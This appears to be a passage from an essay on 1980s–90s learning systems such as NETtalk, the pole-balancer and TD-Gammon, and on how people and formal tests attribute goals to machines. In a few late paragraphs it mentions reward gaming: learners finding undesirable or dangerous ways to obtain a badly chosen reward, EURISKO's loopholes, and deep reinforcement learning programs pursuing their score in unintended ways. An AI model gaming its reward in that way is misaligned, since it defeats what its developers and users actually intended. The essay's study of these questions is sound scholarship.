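Consider a network with one unit in each layer. Its output should be 1 if a "th" is voiced, as in "these", and 0 if it is unvoiced, as in "thesis". The word is "thesis", the first connection has a weight of 1, and the second has a weight of 2. The arithmetic follows the equations that Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) give in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. (This is Charles Rosenberg, not the Rosenberg who wrote about AI's impact on society.)

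1. *Forward pass.* The input unit sends a 1. The hidden unit receives 1 × 1 = 1 and outputs 0.731. The output unit receives 0.731 × 2 = 1.462 and outputs 0.812.
2. *Error.* The correct answer is 0, so the squared error is 0.812² = 0.659.
3. *Backward pass.* The procedure multiplies the output unit's miss by its sensitivity to a change in its input: (0 − 0.812) × 0.812 × (1 − 0.812) = −0.124. It then carries this figure back through the second connection to the hidden unit: −0.124 × 2 × 0.731 × (1 − 0.731) = −0.049.
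4. *Changed weight.* With a learning rate of 1, the first weight falls by 0.049, from 1 to 0.951.

If the same word goes through the network again, the output is 0.809 and the squared error is 0.654, a tiny improvement. In practice the procedure adjusts every weight, including the second one here, and repeats this over thousands of examples.

### What "the network minimises error" means

In the example, the training procedure minimised the error, in steps 2 to 4. Researchers often say that the network minimises error, which makes it sound as if the network is trying to avoid error. But the network only carried out step 1, and the correct answer was never one of its inputs. After training, only the forward pass remains, and the network would still output 0.809 if the right answer were 1.

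The objective function explains how a network got its weights, but the trained network need not have that objective as a goal, just as nobody thinks a key is trying to open a door because a locksmith filed it to fit the lock.

Training could still produce a goal. Barto and Sutton discussed a similar gap in animals, drawing on the work of the physiologist Harry Klopf. Evolution favours animals that survive and reproduce, but an animal's direct goal may be to experience certain sensations as often as possible. Survival and reproduction would then be side effects, though not accidental ones. If that is right, a process that selects for one thing can produce a creature that pursues another. The objective function alone therefore does not determine whether a trained system ends up with the goal its trainers had in mind, a different goal, or none.

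### NETtalk

NETtalk, the best-known network of the period, clearly had no goal. Sejnowski and Rosenberg built it to turn English spelling into speech sounds, or phonemes. It took seven letters at a time as input, produced a sound for the middle one, then moved along by one letter. The standard version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. The output units represented each sound by features such as voicing. The network had 18,629 weights, including a threshold for each unit, all initially set to small random numbers.

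The first training text was a 1,024-word transcript of a first-grader's informal speech. The network soon distinguished vowels from consonants, but it used the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, so its output sounded like babbling. Next it learned the boundaries between words. After ten passes through the text the speech was understandable, and after 50 passes 95% of the phonemes were correct. On another 439 words from the same child, which the network had not trained on, it got 78% right.

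Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained networks on the 1,000 most common words in a pocket dictionary, which are among the most irregular in English. Accuracy levelled off at 82% with no hidden units but reached 98% with 120, which shows why a method for training hidden units mattered so much. The larger network then scored 77% on the whole 20,012-word dictionary, and 90% after five training passes through it.

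DECtalk, a commercial product from Digital, the company that used XCON, already did the same job. Like XCON, it relied on hand-written rules, which it used for words that weren't in its large table of common and irregular words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg bypassed the table and rules and used only DECtalk's voice. NETtalk replaced the written rules with learned weights, but both systems turned letters into sounds.

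Under the definition of a goal-directed agent, NETtalk pursued no goal. It received no information about what happened to its sounds, so it would have produced the same phonemes if someone had unplugged the loudspeaker or if every listener had misunderstood. Its choice of phoneme for one letter did not affect which letter came next. Sejnowski and Rosenberg described the network as "only a small part of a larger system that makes decisions" and that compares its performance with a goal, but they had not built the larger system.

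Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared NETtalk with people. It improved with practice along the same kind of curve as human skills, and it had trouble with the soft "c", as children do. But they found it too simple to be a good model of how children learn to read, since children can already talk when they start. They saw human qualities in how NETtalk learned, but did not describe it as wanting anything.

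### Looking inside a network

A doctor using MYCIN could ask for the reason behind a question, and the program would display the rule that had prompted it. NETtalk had no equivalent, because its knowledge of the soft "c" was spread over many of its 18,629 weights, and listing those weights would not explain a pronunciation.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg still learned a good deal by studying the hidden units. About a fifth of them were highly active for any given letter. A few had obvious roles, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several patterns. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they calculated the average activity of each of the 80 hidden units, then grouped the pairings that produced similar activity. The vowels separated completely from the consonants. Three networks that started from different random weights ended up with completely different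 weights but much the same groupings.

Understanding a network took a statistical study by specialists, and correcting one was different from correcting a rule base. When XCON made a mistake, McDermott could often copy the faulty rule and add a condition. In NETtalk, no single unit or connection was essential. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random amounts of up to 0.5 to all the weights and found little effect on performance. They presented this as an advantage, because a damaged network still worked and recovered quickly with retraining. But it also meant there was no particular place to look for a mistake.

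By McCarthy's reasoning, ascribing wants to NETtalk should have been more useful than ascribing them to MYCIN, because NETtalk's workings were harder to understand. Yet NETtalk's builders described it in terms of practice, memory and damage. It would be hard to say what NETtalk wanted, because it did nothing that a want would help to explain.

### The argument about minds

The main theoretical dispute of the time was whether networks could explain human thought. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed hypotheses that he considered incompatible with traditional models of the mind, in which thinking means operating on symbols, much as an expert system does. He placed the explanation at a level between symbols and neurons, where numbers stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use.

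Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that networks miss something basic about thought, which they called its systematicity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Abilities to think related thoughts come together.
2. Symbolic models explain this, because both thoughts are built from the same parts by the same rules of combination.
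3. Connectionist models do not operate on structured symbols, so they have no comparable reason to expect the two abilities to come together.
4. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level of thought, though a network might be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

Connectionists answered by building networks that they said met the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several of these networks and notes that it was generally unclear whether they met it.

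Goals were only a side issue in this dispute. Smolensky had written that a river fails to count as a cognitive system only because it cannot meet many different goals in many different circumstances. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in a footnote that this depends on how one counts goals, since a river could be said to have the goal of getting halfway to the sea, then of covering half the remaining distance, and so on. They thought the real difference is that people have internal states that represent goals and help to cause their behaviour, while rivers do not.

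Fodor and Pylyshyn's test fits poorly with the main explanation, because the machine that passes it most easily is Shakey, a symbolic robot whose planner worked from an explicit statement of its goal. A network of the 1980s contained no such statement. Fodor and Pylyshyn also reported that connectionism appealed to some philosophers because they believed that everyday notions such as goals and beliefs misled psychologists. For those supporters, networks were a reason to talk less about goals. Evidently, not everyone who thought about both kinds of system found it obvious that a trained network is more likely than a symbolic program to have aims of its own.

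Critics of neural networks also complained that the networks could do too little, rather than too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that researchers had tried out many interesting mechanisms but had very little idea what these mechanisms were good for in general.

### Reward instead of correction

A few learning systems of the period did act, using reinforcement learning. Barto (2019) says in *Reinforcement Learning* that this approach remained on the margin of AI until relatively recently. He attributes this partly to researchers confusing it with error correction, the method used to train NETtalk, in which a teacher supplied the right answer for every letter. In reinforcement learning, a critic only rates how good the result was, and it needs no information about what the right action would have been or even which action the system took.

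Barto had come to the subject in the late 1970s, on a project for the US Air Force to assess Klopf's theory that each neuron seeks something like pleasure and avoids something like pain. Barto and Sutton called their artificial neurons "goal-seeking" components. They described components with their own preferences and interests, which could make progress towards their goals even in hostile surroundings. They used the word "goal" in a sense much closer to the ordinary one than MYCIN's builders, who had used it for a question to answer, and they presented goal-seeking components as a promising way to build intelligent machines.

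### The pole-balancing learner

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, tested a learner made of two such components on a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. The learner had to keep the pole up by pushing the cart left or right along a short track with a fixed force. It had no model of how carts or poles behave, and its only outside feedback was a penalty when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track.

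The difficulty was working out which of many pushes had caused a fall. The learner dealt with it like this:

1. It sorted the situation by the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole. In a follow-up by Selfridge, Sutton and Barto (1985), this gave 162 regions.
2. One component, now called the actor, chose a push. The choice depended on a weight for the current region and on some random noise, so that the learner would try different actions.
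3. The other component, the critic, learned to predict the coming penalty. If a push led to a region where failure seemed less likely, the actor became more likely to repeat that push in the same region. If the outlook worsened, it became less likely to.
4. After a failure, the cart and pole returned to their starting positions and another trial began.

The critic evaluated each of the actor's pushes immediately, long before the pole fell. Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal report in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection* that the learner balanced the pole for more than 60,000 time steps by its hundredth trial. That is about 20 minutes of simulated time at the rate Selfridge and his co-authors used. An earlier program, BOXES, took 600 trials to reach 72,000 steps.

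Rosen and colleagues ran the experiment again, with ten runs of 100 trials each. By the end, the actor alone averaged 1,578 steps before failure, and the actor with the critic averaged 131,297. They then rewarded the actor for returning to a situation it had already been in, with more reward for a quicker return, and the average rose to 400,736. This reward measured repetition, which was not what they ultimately wanted, but it worked because the learner could keep repeating itself on this task only if the pole stayed up.

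If someone had reversed the motor, so that a push to the left moved the cart right, a program with fixed rules would have kept dropping the pole. This learner would have dropped it for a while and then changed its pushes, because it chose them for their effects. It was therefore a goal-directed agent in a very small way. It learned, chose actions by the consequences it had experienced, and acted over many steps, lacking only breadth.

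Selfridge and his co-authors wrote that a system that can discover how to reach a goal when told only what the goal is is more powerful than one that needs fuller instructions. Later writers on misalignment worried about this freedom to choose the means. In the 1980s the pole-balancer became a standard test, and other researchers competed to solve it in fewer trials. Rosen and colleagues report that one connectionist system needed an average of 10,000 trials before it could balance the pole for 7,000 steps.

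### TD-Gammon

By the early 1990s a network was using the same general approach to play backgammon at close to the highest human level. Tesauro's program, described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), estimated the likely result of a position. At each turn it scored every legal move and chose the one with the best expected outcome. It learned by playing both sides, starting with random weights. Its early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 for human players.

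After each move, the program changed its weights by

α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Y is the network's estimate of the outcome, and ∇Y measures how much each weight contributed to it. The learning rate, α, is a small constant. As in Samuel's checkers player, the correction is based on the difference between an earlier estimate and a later one. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the correction reaches still earlier estimates. With λ at 0.7, the estimate from two moves before gets 49% of it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Samuel's program computed its estimates with a weighted sum, whereas TD-Gammon used a network with hidden units.

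With no knowledge of strategy at all, a network with 40 hidden units played 200,000 games against itself and became about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from expert games and had won a computer championship in 1989. Tesauro then added hand-designed descriptions of the board, and the program went well beyond it. He tested three versions against leading players:

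| Version | Games | Net result in points | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Bill Robertie, a former world champion, was the opponent in the last series and was behind until the final game. He thought the program would be the favourite against any human in a long session because it never got tired or careless.

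TD-Gammon changed how expert players played. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls by moving one piece to an exposed but promising point. TD-Gammon's analysis rated a different move higher. A few leading players tried the new move and won tournaments, and within a few years the old one had almost disappeared. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, told Tesauro that the program's judgement was far better than his own. He called it "a smart machine which learns from experience" and counted its lack of emotional bias among its strengths.

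TD-Gammon surprised AI researchers too. Barto recalls that reinforcement learning had a deserved reputation for being slow. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and the standard exact method would have needed more than 1,000 years to go through them once. TD-Gammon instead learned only from the positions that came up in play.

Woolsey and Robertie credited TD-Gammon with judgement, experience and original ideas. In their comments they treated it as an exceptionally good player and teacher, and did not suggest that it might want something its maker did not. They had little reason to think so, because Tesauro wanted a program that won at backgammon and the score measured exactly that. When TD-Gammon surprised people, it had usually found a better move, rather than a loophole as EURISKO had.

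### Learning without much reach

NETtalk suggests that learning alone did not lead people to attribute aims to a machine, even when they could not easily inspect what it had learned. The pole-balancer and TD-Gammon were closer to goal-directed agents because they chose actions based on their consequences. The pole-balancer's builders readily spoke of goals, but as an engineering objective, much as Lenat had spoken of EURISKO's initiative.

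The evidence for calm is limited, though, and it would be wrong to conclude that nobody in the period worried about networks with aims. The evidence comes mostly from technical papers by people who built these systems or were trying to improve on them, and public fears would not appear in such papers. Mey, in *A Pragmatic Look at Artificial Intelligence*, discussed what might follow from putting connectionist machines "in a human surrounding". Minsky had also warned in 1984 about future programs that combine learning with the pursuit of goals.

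The main explanation can account for the lack of alarm, because the networks were still missing some of the relevant features. NETtalk did not act, and the other two acted only in simulations of a single task. But the networks were also very small. A VAX-11/780, the computer that XCON configured, could train a network of 10,000 weights at only about two letters a second. Someone who thinks that people fear machines only when they become powerful would therefore also have expected no alarm.

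TD-Gammon helps a little, because it was good at its task. If skill in one field were enough to cause alarm, the backgammon experts should have felt some. But a program can beat nearly everyone at backgammon and still be unable to affect anything else, so its success does not rule out weakness in that broader sense. The same was true of a program that Barto's student Robert Crites trained in the 1990s to control four lifts in a ten-storey building. In simulation, it outperformed the best methods the researchers knew of, but the work never went beyond simulation because Crites finished his doctorate and took a job in another field.

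Barto's later view gives weight to both explanations. He compares a badly chosen reward to King Midas's wish and to the magic in Wiener's stories, which grants wishes literally, and warns that a learner may find undesirable or dangerous ways to obtain the reward. He adds that this is less of a problem in simulations, where most of the notable applications had stayed, but becomes critical once a system acts in the physical world. On this account the danger comes from the way the system learns, but people have little reason to notice it until the system can do some damage. Hinton, who had helped to develop backpropagation, became known for his warnings only decades later, when networks were vastly larger and far more capable. A better test would be a program that is still harmless but pursues its score in a way its makers plainly did not intend. Deep reinforcement learning, which combined rewards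 with much larger networks, later produced many such programs.

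## When people and formal tests find goals in a machine

Saying that a program pursues a score in a way its makers did not intend assumes that the program has a goal. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied what leads people to judge that something has a goal, and more recently computer scientists have tried to make this judgement by calculation. Researchers can use the calculations to check whether expert systems really lacked goals, and the psychology to check whether the four features in the main explanation are what make people see goals in a machine.

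### Moving shapes and efficient paths

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel described a film made with cardboard cut-outs on a sheet of glass. For about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. Gordon and Hobbs (2017), in *Commonsense Psychology and Psychology*, report that 114 undergraduate women at Smith College watched it, in three groups. Heider and Simmel asked one group to write down what happened, and only one student in that group described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described living beings acting on purpose, for example by describing a collision between two shapes as a fight.

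In Heider and Simmel's study, 97% of one group of students described the large triangle as aggressive or a bully, and 75% described the disc as frightened, timid or the like, according to UC San Diego's teaching website *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*. Heider and Simmel had asked this group what kind of person each shape was, so the question already treated the shapes as people. The unprompted accounts are better evidence that people spontaneously see purposes in movement. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of later research, reports that other shapes and films of only 13 to 23 seconds can also convey a story.

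Infants seem to do something similar before they can talk. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, relied on the fact that infants look longer at things they do not expect. The infants repeatedly watched a circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle, until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the barrier. Sometimes the circle made the same jump, and sometimes it went straight to the other circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. They had apparently expected the circle to take the shortest route. A comparison group that had first watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way showed no such difference.

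*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) reports similar evidence from nine-month-olds and argues that the infants need not be thinking about minds. We can say that the chicken crossed the road "to get to the other side" without adding that it wanted to be there. On this account, infants start by explaining actions by their outcomes, and later build on this to explain them by what someone wants.

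This research supports two of the four features in the main explanation, because a circle that changes its route when an obstacle disappears looks as if it is choosing its movements by where they lead, and doing so over several steps. It does not support the idea that learning is a cue, because nothing in the animations learned. It also suggests why Shakey, which rolled around rooms pushing blocks, made a better "electronic person" for *Life* magazine than an expert system would have. Users of MYCIN and XCON had no path to watch, because MYCIN printed questions and XCON printed diagrams.

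### ELIZA and the pull of conversation

ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist, is the hardest case for the main explanation. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword and used a template to turn part of the sentence into a reply. If somebody typed that they were unhappy at work, it might ask how long they had been unhappy at work. It did not learn, predict the effect of a reply or work towards any particular state in the user, so it would have asked the same questions of someone who was getting steadily worse.

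In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled being startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. ELIZA had none of the four features and much less knowledge than MYCIN, but it still gave people the impression of a mind.

Research on infants again suggests that this response is basic. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes an experiment in which infants aged 12 to 13 months watched a person talk to a box covered in brown fur. The box answered in beeps of varying pitch, taking turns as in a conversation. It had no face and did not look like an animal, but the exchange was enough for the infants to treat it as an agent. Adults can respond this way too. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which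 found that people ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to machines even when they accept that the machines have none. They do so most reliably when the machine uses language and responds to what they have just said.

ELIZA shows that the four features are not necessary for people to see a mind in a program. It is less clear that people saw a goal. ELIZA's users credited it with listening and understanding, but nobody seems to have suspected it of working towards something. The same gap appeared in 2022, when a Google engineer came to believe that LaMDA, the company's conversational system, was sentient. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* traces the belief to LaMDA's apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness, which a person can discuss without pursuing any plan.

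MYCIN also conversed with its users and called itself "I". If conversation alone made people see goals in a machine, MYCIN should have had some of ELIZA's effect. Perhaps it had a little of that effect and nobody recorded it. But the subject of the conversation may also have mattered, since MYCIN asked about cultures and stains while ELIZA invited people to talk about themselves.

### Planning without longing

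Surveys can draw finer distinctions than whether something has a mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner analysed 2,399 online surveys completed by 2,040 people. In each survey, respondents compared 13 characters in all 78 possible pairs, on either one capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character they liked more. The characters included a baby, an adult woman, a frog, a dog, God, and a robot called Kismet that responded to people with facial expressions and babbling.

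Gray and colleagues found that ratings of 18 mental capacities fell along two dimensions, which they called Experience and Agency. Experience covered capacities such as hunger, fear and pain, and accounted for 88% of the variation. Agency covered self-control, memory and planning, and accounted for another 8%. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience.

Two of the capacities, planning and desire, concern goals. The supplement by Gray and colleagues gives each capacity a loading, a number that shows how closely it goes with each dimension. Planning, which the survey defined as making plans and working toward a goal, loaded more heavily on Agency (0.82) than on Experience (0.55). Desire, defined as longing or hoping for things, loaded more heavily on Experience (0.76) than on Agency (0.64). The ordinary word "want" covers both. People can therefore believe that a machine works toward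 a goal without believing that it longs for anything. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, people typically grant machines some agency but almost no experience.

The same pattern holds for chatbots. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states, from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged 59 for planning, deciding and other traits related to intelligence, and 12 for fear, hope and other traits related to experience. Fifty-seven percent of participants allowed some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious, but the median rating for consciousness was 6.

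The participants also answered questions about the populations of countries, with advice that they thought came from ChatGPT but that came from people who had done the task before. Those who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence were much more willing to take the advice, while those who rated it higher on experience were slightly less willing. In this study, at least, people who believed that a machine could plan and decide were not warier of it.

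The way a machine is presented also affects which mental capacities people attribute to it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, showed 470 people in the United States either no video or one of three short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated 40 mental capacities on a scale from 1 to 7. Across all groups, cognitive capacities averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and physiological ones, such as feeling tired, 1.12. The companion video raised the cognitive average to 5.00, compared with 4.47 for everyone else, and the emotional average to 2.15, compared with 1.62. A second study of 604 people nine months later replicated the effect on these beliefs.

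The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings below those of people who had seen no video. MYCIN's builders had designed it to come across as a tool, but the experiment provides no evidence that such a presentation removes an impression of mind. The emotional ratings, however, were already so low that they had little room to fall.

Chen and colleagues' participants also distinguished skills from aims. "Having intentions" and "having free will" grouped statistically with the emotional capacities, which averaged 1.75, while reasoning and remembering grouped with the cognitive ones. Even in 2024, when language models had learned nearly everything they could do from data, most people without special knowledge of AI apparently credited them with the abilities needed to pursue a goal far more than with goals of their own. This counts against the claim that learning systems gave people an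 intuitive reason for fear. But the participants were thinking of a chatbot that answers questions, and *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* places such models above voice assistants like Alexa in perceived agency but below AI systems that act more autonomously.

### The intentional stance and the thermostat

Chen and colleagues based their videos on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to predict what something will do. Someone predicting a chess computer's next move from the physical stance would trace the currents in its circuits. Someone taking the design stance would assume that the computer works as its makers intended and consult the manual. Someone taking the intentional stance would treat it as a rational player that wants to win, work out its best move, and expect it to play that. The intentional stance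 is by far the quickest of the three here, and Dennett holds that its success in prediction justifies talk of the machine's beliefs and desires.

McCarthy ascribed beliefs and a goal even to a simple thermostat. It could believe that the room was too cold, too hot, or all right, and its one goal was that the room should be all right. He conceded that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat. He chose the example because it is so simple that everyone can see what the ascription amounts to.

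*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses why a thermostat is a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes a reaction, and "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes a goal. The two descriptions are about equally short and predict the same behaviour. A goal is a bad description of a falling stone, because wanting to reach the ground does not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A goal is a much better description than a list of reactions for the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well just by reacting, without looking ahead, but a complete account of its reactions would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" describes its goal in six words.

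A goal can thus be a useful description of a machine without revealing much about how it works. But a goal can also be useless as a description, because for any behaviour someone can invent a goal that fits it perfectly. MYCIN, for example, always achieved the goal of printing whatever its rules implied. A serious test has to rule out such goals, and researchers have tried several ways of doing so.

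### A drug that starts to harm

One example can serve for all of these tests. Suppose that MYCIN recommends a drug for an infection, and the drug starts to harm patients, perhaps because the manufacturer has changed an ingredient. MYCIN keeps recommending it because, as *Common Sense Knowledge* explains, the program derives the treatment from facts about the patient, and those facts have not changed. Doctors complain, MYCIN's developers investigate and rewrite the rules, and the next patient gets a different drug. The team, rather than MYCIN, adapted in order to keep patients well.

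The example is hypothetical, since nobody used MYCIN on the wards. MYCIN did allow for a patient's own bad response to a drug, but its developers had written that in beforehand, and it would still recommend the drug to the next patient with the same infection. It could give different patients different answers, but it could not change its policy, which is the whole pattern that leads from what a system observes to what it does.

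### Comparing two descriptions

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two ways to describe a system. A "device" description states how it reacts to each input, and an "agent" description states what it is trying to achieve. Let D be the probability that the device descriptions, taken together, give to the behaviour that someone has observed, and let G be the probability that the agent descriptions give to it. If the observer starts out undecided, then

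P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

In the most general version, a device description that takes ℓ bits to write down starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves that weight.

They tried a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and to its own last move. An agent could have any one balloon as its goal. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

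| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

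The difference is 6.85 for the triangle that went straight to a balloon, or odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy triangle also counts as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that hardly any simple set of reactions would have got it there.

This method might well classify MYCIN as an agent if it were tested on ordinary patients. The goal "Find a safe drug for every likely organism" is far shorter than several hundred rules, and it would be enough to predict most of MYCIN's advice. Once the drug began to harm people, predictions based on that goal would get the prescription wrong every time, and the evidence would shift towards classifying MYCIN as a device. Someone who had already read the rules would never have doubted that it was one. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that depends on what the observer knows.

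Kenton and colleagues object that the method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it could misclassify the pipe-blocking rock in their example as an agent. MYCIN before the change is a more complex case of the same problem, although its authors deliberately made it fit the patients' needs.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues therefore ask whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

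0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If somebody lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns this and starts going left passes the test.

For the drug, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. *Change what the drug does to patients, and give the system a chance to find out.* If its way of choosing drugs stays the same, it is not choosing them for their effect on patients.
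2. *Cut the advice off from the patients, for instance by having every doctor ignore it, and change the drug's effects again.* A system that chose drugs for the patients' sake should now stop responding, because its choice no longer makes any difference to them.
3. *Separate the means from the end.* Imagine that killing the bacteria no longer helped anyone recover. If the system still adjusted its choices to whatever killed bacteria, then dead bacteria would be its goal and recovery would not.

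MYCIN fails at the first step. Its developers would pass all three steps, and so would MYCIN and its developers taken together as one system. Kenton and colleagues judge the thermostat the same way. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

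By this standard, nearly every tool counts as an agent if its maker is included, as a hammer would together with a blacksmith. The result for MYCIN and its developers therefore shows only where the adapting happens. In an expert system it happened in people, who were already known to have goals and could explain what they had changed and why. If the drug had started to harm patients in 1978 and MYCIN's recommendation had changed, everyone would have known that people had changed it.

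Other systems put the adapting part somewhere else:

- *A classifier.* Suppose a network has learned from thousands of old cases to name the drug that a specialist would choose. When the drug turns harmful, the network still names it. If engineers later retrain it on new cases, its answers change, but only because the specialists in those cases had already changed theirs. People are still doing the adapting, though they no longer write the new rule.
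- *A reinforcement learner.* Suppose a program gets a reward whenever a patient recovers. If it is still learning, it will harm some patients, receive less reward and shift to another drug, without anyone telling it what went wrong. If its builders stopped the training before the drug changed, it will go on prescribing the drug as MYCIN did. Kenton and colleagues accordingly count the training process as an agent, but in general not the finished policy.
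- *A language model.* Its weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so with no news of the problem it too will go on recommending the drug. But if a user pastes in a safety warning, a capable model will probably suggest something else, even if nobody foresaw that kind of warning.

The language model is the difficult case. Strictly speaking, its policy is frozen and the warning is another input, like the news that a patient had responded badly to a drug. But MYCIN could accept only the facts its developers had provided for. Kenton and colleagues observe that humans pass their test easily, partly because an experimenter can tell them in words how the consequences of their actions have changed. An experimenter can now tell a language model in the same way. Whether this makes the model an agent depends on whether reading the warning counts as finding out about the world. Under the definition,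 whoever sets up the test decides this. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency" and notes that the AI community's conditions for agency are much looser than the ones people apply to humans.

### Putting a number on it

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better someone could predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, the score is

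max over β of the average of [ log P_β(choice) − log(1/n) ]

The predicted probability of a choice, P_β(choice), is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents how competently the system pursues the goal. When β is zero, the prediction is a random guess, and as β grows, the prediction concentrates on the best option. Because the score is the maximum over β, an agent that pursues the goal poorly can still score above zero.

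Suppose that in half of all periods the first of two drugs cures patients and the second harms them, while in the other half the effects are reversed. Recovery has a utility of +1 and harm of −1. A team that always switched to the right drug would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. A team that chose the right drug 80% of the time would score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the same two scores for a mouse that always goes towards cheese and one that does so 80% of the time. MYCIN recommends the first drug throughout, so the goal of recovery predicts its choices no better than chance, and it scores 0.

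The score depends heavily on which patients are in the sample. MYCIN scores the full 0.69 if they all come from before the change, and also if they all come from after it, because a system that reliably does the worst thing is as predictable from the goal as one that reliably does the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. They also warn that a change in circumstances can alter the score, and suggest that tests like Kenton and colleagues' might distinguish true goals from those that only happen to fit.

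A system scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, so a classifier whose answers nobody reads scores zero for the goal of patients' recovery. In a small simulated world with a cliff, the score for reaching a target fell as MacDermott and colleagues made the system's moves more random. It also fell as they enlarged the target, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the system was trying to succeed.

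Under this method, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of producing exactly its own output. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very insightful. An evaluator has to choose some effect beyond the text, such as whether the patient gets better, and may choose the wrong one. A low score means there is little evidence for that particular goal, but the system may still have another.

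### Whether goals can be measured at all

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) think that the difficulty is more basic. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same run. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to find it as any other. When two mice react to each other, the calculations can quickly become too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a chosen model fits.

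Their point about overlapping goals applies to the drug. As long as it both cures the patient and kills the bacteria, MYCIN's prescriptions fit either goal. If the drug starts to damage the kidneys but still kills the bacteria, and MYCIN keeps recommending it, the advice fits only the second goal. An evaluator who had considered only that goal would not notice a problem. Only a further change, such as the bacteria becoming resistant to the drug, would show that MYCIN was not trying to kill them either.

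Rajcic and Søgaard are probably right that every test depends on someone choosing a goal and deciding where the system ends. But once people have made those choices, the differences between systems are real and don't depend on what observers think. If the goal is "recovery" and the system is the program alone, MYCIN keeps prescribing the harmful drug, while the reinforcement learner that is still learning stops prescribing it.

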